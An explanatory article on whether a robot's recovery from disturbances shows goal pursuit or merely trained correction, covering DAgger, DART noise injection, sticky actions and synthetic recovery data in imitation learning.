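# Training-Time Noise and Recovery as Evidence of Goal Pursuit

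## What is recovery supposed to show about an agent's goals?

Recovery means reaching the usual end state after a disturbance during the task. Researchers often treat it as a sign that an artificial agent pursues a goal. If someone knocks a robot arm ten centimetres to the left as it reaches for a cup, and the arm curves back and grasps the cup, most onlookers would say it was trying to grasp the cup. But engineers train many robots while deliberately disturbing the robot, its simulator or the person demonstrating the task, and a robot trained this way may only be applying a correction it learned from examples. The distinction matters because the two explanations can predict different behaviour in situations that training never covered.

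### From recovery to goals

The case for reading a goal into the arm is that a process aiming at an outcome still gets there by another route when something pushes it off course, while a process heading nowhere in particular ends up somewhere else. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint uses this difference to define an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that keeps this tendency when something perturbs it on the way.

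One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. If a programmer overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it continues from 3 and still converges on 1.414. A negative number would send it to −1.414 instead, so the set of guesses that lead to 1.414, called its basin of attraction, excludes negative numbers. A satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one.

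The definition does not require a represented goal, which is an internal variable that encodes the outcome sought and redirects action across many states when it changes. A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever someone knocks it. Flint also classes a tree as an optimizing system, since it can grow a new trunk after a forester cuts the old one at the base, but denies that it is a goal-directed agent. Recovery alone therefore shows only that the robot arm is an optimizing system, as the ball and the tree are.

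Flint's essay also describes retargetability, which is much closer to what people mean when they say the arm was after the cup. A system is retargetable if a very small change to it gives it a new target, which it then reaches as robustly as the old one. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that carries a vase to one spot will make it carry the vase to another, but no comparably small change makes the ball roll somewhere else. Knocking the arm aside doesn't test whether the arm is retargetable.

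Some later work deliberately defines goal-directedness in terms of behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The paper measures how much better modelling the mouse as a more or less competent cheese-seeker predicts its moves than guessing at random does. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

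The calculation uses only the probabilities of the moves, so a mouse with two fixed reflexes, "smell on the left, go left" and "smell on the right, go right", also gets the full 0.69. That is fine for a measure of predictive usefulness, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Luck is already an implausible explanation for the arm finding the cup. A more serious alternative is that training taught the arm those movements.

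### How a policy learns, and how it drifts

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, such as a camera image into a movement of its joints. The simplest way to train one from examples is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on a demonstrator's actions. For example, a person steers a robot arm to a cup two hundred times, and the network learns to output, for each image, the movement the person made.

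The weakness of this method is covariate shift, the difference between the states a policy was trained on and those its own errors lead it into. If the person always kept the hand within a centimetre of a good path and the robot drifts three centimetres off, the training data has no image like the one the camera now captures. The unfamiliar image leads to a worse movement, which leads to an even less familiar image, and the errors compound.

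Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on how much worse a policy can do than the demonstrator it imitates. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at a step in the demonstrator's states, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. This is because the policy can slip at any of the T steps, and one slip can leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, leading to as many as T further mistakes. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a policy that recovered immediately would make about 0.1 mistakes per run, while the bound for one that never recovers is 10. Ross and colleagues note that on some problems the excess loss does grow in proportion to T².

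Compounding errors can be worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint movements, a smooth deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. They also proved that plain behaviour cloning limits this compounding if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the state space.

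Recovery looks impressive because clean demonstrations don't teach a cloned policy to handle disturbances, and current robots still handle them unevenly. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested policies from states where an earlier run had gone wrong. It replayed the recorded actions up to that point, then let each policy try to finish the original task. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of runs from the normal start and 48.00% from the disturbed states. The best recovery rate among six policies was 64.40%, achieved by π0.5, which had a lower success rate than UnifoLM from the normal start (94.17%). The absolute numbers partly reflect selection, since the study kept only scenarios that a group of reference policies solved between 10% and 90% of the time. Still, a high success rate on undisturbed runs does not guarantee recovery,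 so recovery needs an explanation when it does occur.

### Three explanations of a successful grasp

Before anyone knocks the arm, at least three different mechanisms could be bringing it to the cup.

In replay, the controller runs through a stored, fixed list of movements in order, whatever the camera shows. The hand reaches the cup because the cup is in the same place as during training.

In **trained correction**, the policy responds to the current image, and it corrects deviations in ways fitted to those it met in training. It needs no internal variable for the goal, and it can work through either literal memory or a local feedback rule. With literal memory, the policy in effect looks up the stored example most similar to the current image and outputs the movement that followed. If the examples include a hand ten centimetres to the left followed by a movement to the right, the arm moves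 right. A local feedback rule is more compact and covers more cases. Suppose the rule is "at every step, move back by half the sideways distance to the path that the demonstrations followed". A displacement of ten centimetres shrinks to five, then to two and a half, and after four steps to about 0.6. A network that has fitted this rule to displacements of four and eight centimetres will also handle six, which no example contained. The rule doesn't refer to the cup, and the hand reaches it only because the path ends there.

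In **pursuit of a represented goal**, some internal variable encodes the outcome "hand on cup", and the policy uses that variable to select movements. Changing the variable would send the hand somewhere else from almost any starting position.

A real network may well mix literal memory and a feedback rule, with the rule operating near the demonstrated path and something closer to look-up further out. The distinction matters because a feedback rule can produce recovery from a displacement absent from the training data. The half-the-distance rule does so by interpolation, so this kind of recovery doesn't show that an agent is doing more than applying what it was taught.

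### What a disturbance does rule out

Disturbing an agent is a very good way to test whether it is only replaying a fixed sequence of actions. The clearest demonstration comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. It was originally deterministic: the same inputs from the same start always gave the same result. An agent could therefore score well by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it blindly. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) studied an algorithm built to do this, called the Brute. It records every history of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

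Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. A stored sequence of ten inputs, each different from the one before, gets through undisturbed only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). Machado and colleagues tested the Brute with and without sticky actions, alongside a simpler learning method and Deep Q-Networks (DQN), neural networks that learn from the screen how much score each action is likely to bring. The average scores for the Brute and DQN were as follows.

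| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute loses more than 95% of its score, while DQN loses about 11%. The Brute would have looked better than DQN at both Asterix and Space Invaders if they had been tested only on the deterministic versions.

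The timing of the disturbance matters too. Other researchers had tried to prevent memorization by varying the start of the game, for instance with a random number of idle steps. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well then, because everything after the start remains predictable. Similarly, according to *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), the usual robotic manipulation benchmarks fix their perturbations before the episode begins, so a policy never has to revise a motion it has already started.

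Policies that respond to their surroundings can also replay planned movements for short periods. In Boston Dynamics' *large behavior models atlas find new footing*, the policy that controls the humanoid robot Atlas outputs 48 actions at a time, and the robot generally executes 24 of them, about 0.8 seconds' worth, before the policy runs again. The planned movements are fixed during those 0.8 seconds, so a recovery is evidence about feedback only if it spans several such periods.

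### The confound

If the arm curves back to the cup after being knocked, it isn't just replaying a fixed sequence of movements. It may have learned corrections in training, or it may represent a goal. Recovery can't distinguish between these explanations if training included disturbances like the knock, because a policy that had only learned its corrections well would also return to the cup.

The problem already arises in the Atari results. Machado and colleagues scored their agents during learning, so DQN had trained with the same sticky actions that it withstood, and they recommend sticky actions for training as well as evaluation. They also reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone on agents that evolve neural networks. One version memorized action sequences. The other trained with random perturbations, and it did worse in the undisturbed games but held up better when the experimenters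 added mild randomness. The training noise is enough to explain the difference, without assuming that the sturdier version had a goal that the other lacked.

Boston Dynamics describes the same thing happening on a physical robot. Early versions of the Atlas policies could not react when a part fell on the floor or the lid of a bin closed. The team then demonstrated recoveries from such mishaps and retrained the network without changing the algorithm, and the new policies could react. Boston Dynamics attributes this ability to experience in training, but a visitor who saw only the finished robot pick up a dropped part would be tempted to say that it was determined to finish the job. Some training methods produce demonstrations of recovery by design. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the demonstrator has to show how to recover.

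Published interpretations of recovery can go beyond the evidence. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which presents a method for training robots from demonstrations, includes a test in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and then moves to a finishing zone. When the experimenters shifted the block, the robot changed course, pushed it back into place and carried on to the zone. They took this as a sign that the policy may be able to "synthesize novel behavior" when it meets unseen observations. They may be right, but people who push a block into position overshoot and correct from the other side, so the demonstrations may have included similar corrections. Whether the behaviour was novel depends on the training data and can't be determined just by watching the robot recover.

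## How does noise added to demonstrations teach an agent to correct itself?

Noise injection means disturbing the demonstrator's actions during data collection so that the data include the demonstrator's corrections. The need for this became clear in early attempts to clone human driving. In the late 1980s, the ALVINN project trained a neural network to steer a car from images of the road, but Laskey and colleagues recount that the car would drift to the side and not come back. The human drivers who supplied the data had always kept to the centre of the road, so the network had no examples of steering back from the edge. This problem is called covariate shift.

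Researchers can supply examples of recovery by letting the learner make mistakes and asking a demonstrator how to correct them. DAgger is the standard method for this. Researchers can also inject noise that forces small mistakes on the demonstrator, then record how she corrects them. DART, the best-known method of this kind, was developed in response to DAgger's shortcomings.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to keep the errors of plain cloning from compounding. A policy first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs on its own, and the demonstrator labels every state it visits with the action she would have taken there. These new pairs are added to the old data, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take the controls for a fraction of the steps, which keeps poor policies from reaching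 states that no competent policy would visit.

After enough rounds, the total cost of the best policy exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε plus a constant. Here T is the number of steps, ε is the policy's error rate on the states that the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can return to her normal course within a few steps, u is small. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the leading term is 0.3, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If she can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. The theory of noise injection also depends on how well the demonstrator recovers.

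Laskey and colleagues used DAgger to teach a robot to push its way through clutter on a flat surface, and reached a 90% success rate with 160 demonstrations. But they found the method awkward, because the demonstrator had to go through recorded images afterwards and drag an overlay to where the robot should have moved, without seeing what that movement would have led to. In a related study, ten people trained a robot with both DAgger and plain cloning, and cloning did better, apparently because the labels people added afterwards were poor. DAgger also requires a physical robot to act on bad policies for most of its training, and frequent retraining takes a lot of computation.

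### DART, step by step

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) keeps the demonstrator in control throughout but adds noise to her commands. Suppose she is steering a robot arm towards a cup and commands "two centimetres forward". Before the motors execute the command, the software adds a random movement of one centimetre to the left. She sees that the robot's hand is in the wrong place, and her next command is "two centimetres forward, one to the right". The data now include an image of the displaced hand paired with a movement that brings it back.

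The training label is the command the demonstrator gave, before the software added noise to it, so the learner copies her corrections and not the noise. Over many demonstrations, the noise spreads the hand's positions over a funnel-shaped region around the usual path, and at each point in that region the data contain a command that leads back towards the middle.

Laskey and colleagues explain why this should help by splitting the learner's error in two. Let J be the total disagreement between the learner's actions and the demonstrator's over a run, added up step by step. Then:

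J on the learner's own runs = (J on the learner's own runs − J on the demonstrator's runs) + J on the demonstrator's runs

The bracketed difference is the shift, and the last term is the loss. The equation is always true because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it separates two problems that need different solutions. More data or a larger network reduces the loss. ALVINN's problem was shift, because the network could match the driver closely in the middle of the road and still fail near the edge.

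DART tries to reduce the shift by making the demonstrator's runs resemble the ones the learner will produce. If the disagreement at each step lies between 0 and 1, the following bound holds:

|J on the noised demonstrator's runs − J on the learner's runs| ≤ T·√(KL/2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the noised demonstrator's distribution of runs fits the learner's runs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With T = 100, a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 10, and 0.0002 allows a gap of up to 1. The gap can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once KL reaches 2.

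Without noise, a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state has zero probability of producing a run that contains the learner's error, so the KL divergence is infinite as soon as the learner makes one. Gaussian noise makes it finite by giving every possible command some probability. Laskey and colleagues conclude that noise improves on plain cloning in this respect whenever the trained robot will make some errors.

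That result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares upper bounds on error rather than actual errors, and adding any Gaussian noise makes the infinite bound finite, even if the noise is badly chosen. It also assumes that the demonstrator steers as well with noise as without it, which Laskey and colleagues concede may not be true of people. The practical benefit depends on how much noise the software adds and in which directions.

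### Choosing the noise

Ideally the noise would mimic the errors of the finished robot, but nobody knows those errors until the robot has finished training. DART estimates them from a partly trained policy. Let eₜ be the difference between the policy's command and the demonstrator's at step t. The estimated covariance of the noise is the average of these errors multiplied by themselves:

Σ̂ = (1/T) · E[Σₜ eₜeₜᵀ]

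If the policy is typically off by 2 cm sideways and 1 cm forwards, and these errors are uncorrelated, Σ̂ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The noise then pushes the hand about twice as far sideways as forwards. When Laskey and colleagues taught a robot to make a bed, the method added more noise along the bed's horizontal direction, where the sheet's edge varied and the robot erred most.

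The estimate is likely to be too small, because it comes from states near the demonstrator's path, and the finished robot will make larger errors once it has drifted. DART therefore rescales the covariance to match a guess, α, at the total squared error of the final policy:

Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂

The trace, tr Σ̂, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is 5, so the estimated total error over 100 steps is 500. If the experimenter expects the final error to be three times that, α is 1,500 and the diagonal entries become 12 and 3. The typical disturbance grows to about 3.5 cm sideways and 1.7 cm forwards, and the ratio between the two stays the same.

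The whole procedure is a loop:

1. The demonstrator performs a batch of demonstrations while the software adds noise with the current covariance to each command.
2. A policy trains on all the demonstrations so far.
3. The software compares this policy's commands with the demonstrator's and computes a new Σ̂.
4. It rescales Σ̂ using α and returns to the first step.

After a set number of rounds, the final policy trains on the demonstrations from every round. Unlike in DAgger, the robot never acts on its own policy during these rounds.

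### What the experiments found

Laskey and colleagues first compared the methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four bodies that have to move forward without falling over. The demonstrator was a neural network that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). To make imitation difficult, they kept only 50 state–action pairs from each demonstration.

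DART matched DAgger's reward on all four bodies. Plain cloning and a version of DAgger that retrained less often both fell short on two of them, Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, which has 17 controls, DART ran three times as fast as DAgger. During data collection, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger had to run earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. The experimenters also measured the shift directly by comparing the learner's error on its own runs with its error on the demonstrator's. The gap closed faster under DART and DAgger than under plain cloning. This measurement is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the rewards are, since rewards could have improved for other reasons.

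The test with people used a Toyota robot that had to clear a path through food packages in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people with experience in robotics each gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise scaled to three times the estimated error, and noise scaled to six times the estimated error. Each policy was therefore trained on 40 demonstrations. A trial counted as a success if the robot identified the bottle and had a clear path to it. A separate planned movement then carried out the grasp.

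| Training condition | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 49% |
| DART, three times the estimated error | 79% |
| DART, six times the estimated error | 72% |

Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher noise level may have been too hard for the demonstrators to handle. This is plausible because people give worse corrections when they struggle against the controls, but a difference of seven percentage points across four people is weak evidence. The 30-point gain over plain cloning is much harder to dismiss.

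The bed-making robot copied its corrections from demonstrations, but an onlooker might well say it wanted the bed made, because it checked its work and tried again. It used one policy to choose where to grasp the sheet and another to decide whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed. With plain cloning, the training data included few failed attempts, so the second policy had few examples from which to learn what failure looks like. DART disturbed the grasps, which made the training states more varied. When the experimenters put unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot trained with DART covered 97% of the bed with the sheet, compared with 63% for plain cloning.

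Noise helps little when a policy can't represent what the demonstrator does. DART's method for choosing noise assumes that each state has one right action, but a person clearing two objects off a table may start with either. In *Bayesian Disturbance Injection*, by Oh, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), a policy restricted to one action per state averaged the two choices and steered between the objects. DART's method also treated the variation in the demonstrator's choices as error and kept increasing the noise, to potentially unsafe levels. The paper's alternative learns several possible actions per state together with the noise level. On a real robot arm with a human demonstrator, it succeeded in 91% of trials, compared with 51% for the same kind of policy trained without noise. The single-action policies succeeded in 18% of trials with noise and 7% without.

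### Why copied corrections stop errors from growing

The DART bound compares distributions of runs and doesn't explain what the learner has to get right to recover. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed answer. It starts from Simchowitz and colleagues' result that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. For some systems that are unstable without steering, no learning algorithm can avoid this from undisturbed demonstrations alone.

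In the change they analyse, the software adds random noise of a fixed size σ, equally likely in every direction, when it executes the demonstrator's commands, but records the commands without the noise. It adds noise to only some of the demonstrations, typically half. It does not work in rounds or estimate the learner's errors.

In an invented one-dimensional example, a cart is supposed to follow a line, and its sideways offset x grows by 20% per step if nobody steers. With a steering command u, the next offset is 1.2x + u. The demonstrator steers by the rule u = −0.7x, which halves the offset at every step.

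If the demonstrator starts on the line and nothing disturbs her, the offset x and the command u are zero throughout the data. Any rule of the form u = −kx fits such data perfectly, including k = 0, which means never steering. A learner with k = 0 that starts one millimetre off the line is about a metre and a half off after 40 steps. If noise pushes the cart 10 mm to one side during a demonstration, the data also contain her correction, a command of −7 mm at an offset of 10 mm, from which the learner can estimate that k is near 0.7.

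The learner doesn't need to find k exactly, because any value between 0.2 and 2.2 makes the offset shrink. Small constant errors also no longer build up. If the learner has the right k but always steers 1 mm too far to the left, the offset approaches 2 mm and stays there, because each step halves the offset left by earlier errors.

The number k is the demonstrator's first-order response, meaning how much her command changes per unit of displacement near the path. For a robot with many joints, k becomes a matrix, but the argument is the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner's commands in a narrow tube around the path differ from the demonstrator's by less than a fixed fraction of the tube's radius, the whole run stays inside the tube. Matching her first-order response keeps the difference that small, but matching only her actions on the path does not guarantee this.

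Plain noise also tends to reveal the corrections that matter most. Injected noise and the learner's mistakes both affect the robot through its commands, so the noise displaces the robot most in the directions where a bad command would throw it furthest off course. The data therefore contain the strongest evidence about how to correct errors in those directions. They show little about directions that commands hardly affect, but mistakes there grow slowly.

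When the noise is large, it is essential to record the commands as they were before the noise was added. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, Zhang and colleagues used noise that shifted each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies that copied the noisy commands failed badly, while policies that copied the clean ones did better than they did with half as much noise.

The undisturbed demonstrations teach the agent to stay at the target once it gets there. Zhang and colleagues describe a demonstrator who reaches the target in a single step and stays there. Noise always knocks her slightly off target, and in a system with many dimensions it almost never leaves her very close to it. The data therefore contain many examples of returning to the target but practically none of being there, so a learner could fit them all perfectly and still move away once it arrived. One undisturbed demonstration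 rules that out. The grasping study had already included such demonstrations, with 10 of the 40 used to train each DART policy free of noise.

### What the theorem requires

The main result on noise injection, Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues, can be written in simplified form as:

J_traj ≤ C · T · (1/σ²) · J_demo

J_traj measures how far the learner strays from the demonstrator when both start from the same state. It sums the squared differences in their states and actions, capped at 1 per step. J_demo is the learner's squared error on data that are half clean and half noised. C depends on the properties of the robot and the demonstrator but not on the length of the task. A policy that closely fits the mixed data will stay close to the demonstrator's path, and the error multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the task. If errors grew by 10% per step instead, the multiplier over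 100 steps would be almost 14,000 rather than 100.

The theorem requires the demonstrator to recover. Zhang and colleagues formalize this as a kind of stability: if she performs the task from two nearby states, or with slightly different disturbances to her commands, the distance between the two runs obeys

distance at step t ≤ C′ρᵗ⁻¹ · (initial distance) + C′ · Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · (difference in disturbance at step k)

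for some ρ below 1. Old deviations fade by the factor ρ at every step. The cart's demonstrator satisfies this with ρ = 0.5 and C′ = 1. This doesn't assume the problem away, because a learner that steers badly can keep producing larger and larger disturbances even if the demonstrator would have coped with each one. But a demonstrator who doesn't recover from the noise has no recovery to pass on.

The theorem depends on the square of the noise scale σ, so halving the noise makes the bound four times looser, and without noise there is no guarantee. Curvature limits how large the noise can be. Far enough from the path, the demonstrator's response no longer grows in proportion to the displacement, and the first-order argument fails. A sharper version of the bound depends on how often the learner's squared error exceeds a threshold proportional to σ². Up to the limit, larger noise therefore lets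 the learner tolerate larger errors, so experimenters can use the noise scale as a control. With enough data, the learner's squared error rarely exceeds the threshold, and the exact amount of noise hardly matters. Consistent with this, larger noise improved performance in the Half-Cheetah simulations, and the share of undisturbed demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noised ones.

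The theorem fits software demonstrators better than people because it assumes that the demonstrator's command depends only on the current state, whereas people also act on what happened earlier. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that this dependence on the past is inevitable in human demonstrations. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, they found that it had a much larger effect than compounding errors on how many planned movements a robot should execute before looking again.

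### A disagreement about plain noise

In the DART experiments, Laskey and colleagues reported that isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, led to unsafe policies, and they took this as a reason to optimize the noise. But Zhang and colleagues found that isotropic noise performed about as well as the more elaborate DART and DAgger methods on Half-Cheetah, and that both methods could do worse than isotropic noise on Humanoid.

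Most of the conflict probably comes from the size of the noise. The isotropic baseline in the DART paper used noise with a variance of 1 for each control in every task, so the expected squared disturbance per step was 6 on Half-Cheetah and 17 on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues fixed the length of the whole disturbance instead, so their squared disturbance was at most 1 on Half-Cheetah and about 0.06 on Humanoid. By this measure, the DART baseline's noise on Humanoid was more than 270 times as strong. The ratio is rough because the demonstrators and training procedures also differed.

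The appendix to the DART paper supports this explanation. Laskey and colleagues tested noise with random covariances, setting its total size by hand. At a squared disturbance of 0.5, the random noise matched DART. At 0.005 and at 5 (10 for Humanoid), the learner's errors could be drastically higher. The noise in their isotropic baseline exceeded the upper setting on both Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, so that baseline would probably have failed whatever the shape of its noise.

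Zhang and colleagues also limited the noise to a level the Humanoid demonstrator could handle. At the maximum, its early falls lost only about a fifth of the possible data. Noise that knocks the demonstrator down produces examples of falling, with few corrections for the agent to copy. Mixing in undisturbed demonstrations may also have helped, although their results suggest that the proportion matters little when data are plentiful.

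Zhang and colleagues attribute DART's worse performance on Humanoid in the newer study to overly aggressive shaping of the noise. DART derives the shape from a partly trained policy, and they gave it only five rounds of data collection. In the original Humanoid experiment, DART had 50 demonstrations before its first update and then updated after every 25 more.

Noise seems to help when it is a suitable size and the demonstrator can recover from it. Laskey and colleagues point out that DART's estimate of the learner's errors is one way to find that size when nobody knows it beforehand. Whether repeated rounds add anything beyond this is still open, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question to future work. They also caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit very dexterous robots.

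### No goal required

The theorem requires only that the learner's policy not change too abruptly from one state to the next and that it fit the mixed data well. The proof does not refer to a reward, a target or a plan inside the learner. In the cart example, the learner's ability to recover comes entirely from the single number k, and someone who repeatedly pushed the cart would see it return to the line every time.

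A learner that represents a goal could also satisfy the theorem's conditions, provided its commands matched the demonstrator's. The theorem therefore predicts recovery near the demonstrated path whether or not the learner represents a goal.

The bound limits the learner's distance from what the demonstrator would have done, whether or not that succeeds at the task. If the demonstrator reliably misses the cup by five centimetres, the learner will reliably return to a point five centimetres from the cup. If either of them has to be directed at an outcome, it is the demonstrator, and even the demonstrator only has to be stable. In the MuJoCo experiments, the demonstrator was another neural network.

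The corrections can come from low-level controllers instead of the policy network. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) proved a related guarantee for demonstrators who may, for instance, pass an obstacle on either side. In their scheme, simple controllers hold the robot close to each stretch of a demonstrated path, and the learned policy selects which controllers to run. When someone nudges such a robot, much of the recovery may come from a feedback rule that would work equally well on a path to any other destination.

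It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has had this kind of training. Some methods leave the demonstrator undisturbed and compute the disturbances and corrections afterwards, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) does in a simulator. Others, described in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), disturb actions or observations to give later reinforcement learning a wider range of behaviour to build on, rather than to teach correction.

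Disturbances can enter the data without anyone deliberately adding them. In *R2BC* (2025), a person trains a team of robots by controlling one at a time while the others act on their own. This reduced compounding errors about as well as DART and DAgger did. The proposed explanation is that the unpredictable teammates act like injected noise, because the demonstrator keeps having to adjust to them and the robots learn from those corrections.

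## What do recovery demonstrations and synthetic corrections teach?

With noise injection, the demonstrator reacts to a disturbance, and nobody has to decide beforehand where the reaction should lead. Researchers can also deliberately put a robot in an error state, or generate one on a computer, and pair it with a movement that leads out of it. These examples are called recovery data, and whoever makes them has to choose the movement's destination. It can be the demonstrated path, an earlier state that the policy already handles well, or the goal of the task. Each choice can produce an agent that recovers from a small disturbance, but the movements differ, so an experimenter can use the destination to predict what an agent would do if it were only copying.

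The ALVINN project computed such corrections for its road-following network. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the original network, which trained on simulated road images. By the time of his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), it could learn from a human driver in under five minutes. According to lecture slides from Interactive Systems Labs, the software made 14 shifted or rotated copies of the current camera image, showing the road as it would look from a vehicle out of position, and computed a steering direction for each. The current image and its copies replaced 15 older images in a store of 200, the network trained on the whole store once, and the cycle repeated until its steering matched the driver's. The slides also show that when the road was on the left of the image, one unit in the network had learned to favour a left turn, which brings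 the vehicle back to the centre. This simple trained correction doesn't depend on where the vehicle is going.

Nearly three decades later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, perturbed recordings of expert driving so that the training data included collisions and departures from the road. Besides imitation, the training objective encouraged progress and penalized undesirable events, so it depended partly on the consequences of the network's driving.

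### Back to the demonstrated path

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* contains a particularly clear example of corrections that ignore the goal. A robot arm has to reach a target through a narrow, cluttered space. A policy trains on 500 demonstrations and then runs on its own, and an expert takes over whenever it is about to collide or has stalled. (This variant of DAgger, in which the expert decides when to intervene, is called HG-DAgger.) For reproducibility, the expert in these experiments is a path-planning program. The software then surrounds each recorded intervention with synthetic corrections:

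1. It displaces a recorded state by a random amount.
2. It finds the closest point on the recorded trajectory.
3. It picks a state a few time steps further along that trajectory.
4. It computes a smooth movement from the displaced state to that state, with accelerations no larger than those in the demonstrations.
5. It stores this movement as the correct action for the displaced state.

A critically damped controller computes the movement in step 4. In textbook form, its rule is

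acceleration = k(x* − x) − 2√k · v

where x is a joint's position, v its velocity, x* the chosen position on the trajectory, and k the stiffness. The first term pulls the joint towards x* like a spring, and the second brakes it just enough to arrive quickly without overshooting. The target's location appears nowhere in the rule. If someone moved the target but left the recorded trajectory alone, every synthetic correction would stay the same.

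The size of the displacements comes from DART's formula, which needs a guess, α, at the finished policy's total squared error. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* replaces the guess with a measurement. It uses a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If the software adds some noise to the expert's recorded movement and lets the policy remove it, the result lies between what the expert did and what the policy would have done. An arm driven by such blends settles at a distance x from the recorded trajectory, modelled as

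x = W·s / (s + r(1 − s))

Here s is the policy's share of control, r is how strongly the expert corrects compared with the policy, and W is where the arm would settle under the policy alone. With r = 1 and s = 0.5, the arm settles at half of W. Fitting the curve to 13 blends gives W, and α is then the number of steps times W².

On a simulated flat arm with three links, plain cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Expert interventions raised this to 79.9% after one round and 87.3% after five, and adding synthetic corrections raised it to 82.0% and 89.3%. Averaged over the five rounds, the corrections added 2.8 percentage points, about the same as with the best of five fixed noise levels chosen in hindsight. Most of the improvement over plain cloning therefore came from the interventions. In a photorealistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, the corrections raised success from 57.4%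 to 68.8% after one round and from 58.1% to 63.4% after two, but with standard errors of four to six points.

The corrections in the lever experiment were also narrow, because the policy could learn them only from its joint readings. For each displaced state, the software altered the recorded joint positions but kept the original image, which showed the arm where it had been before the displacement.

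The recorded trajectories did depend on the goal, because the planner computed a route to the target from wherever the arm was when it took over. The training data therefore contained both movements planned towards the goal and computed corrections that led back to those movements. Someone who knew only that the policy had "trained on corrections" could not tell which of the two it would apply in a given state.

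A policy can receive the goal as an input and still train on corrections that don't depend on it. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes training delivery robots that are given a goal point. The researchers shifted recorded paths sideways or lengthways by an amount that rises and falls like half a sine wave, and re-rendered the camera views to match. The correction rejoins the recorded path at a scheduled time instead of at the closest point. The half-wave covers 16 past frames and 40 future ones, at five frames per second, so it peaks 12 frames after the present. If the software applies the formula as written, the robot learns to drift slightly further off for 2.4 seconds before coming back.

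### Back to a familiar state

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people correcting a robot's mistake to move it back before finishing the step it was attempting. People usually try to finish the step directly. In one task, a two-armed robot scoops up a burger with a spatula and packs it into a takeaway box. If the scoop is about to fail, the operator moves the arm back to where scooping normally begins and then scoops the burger.

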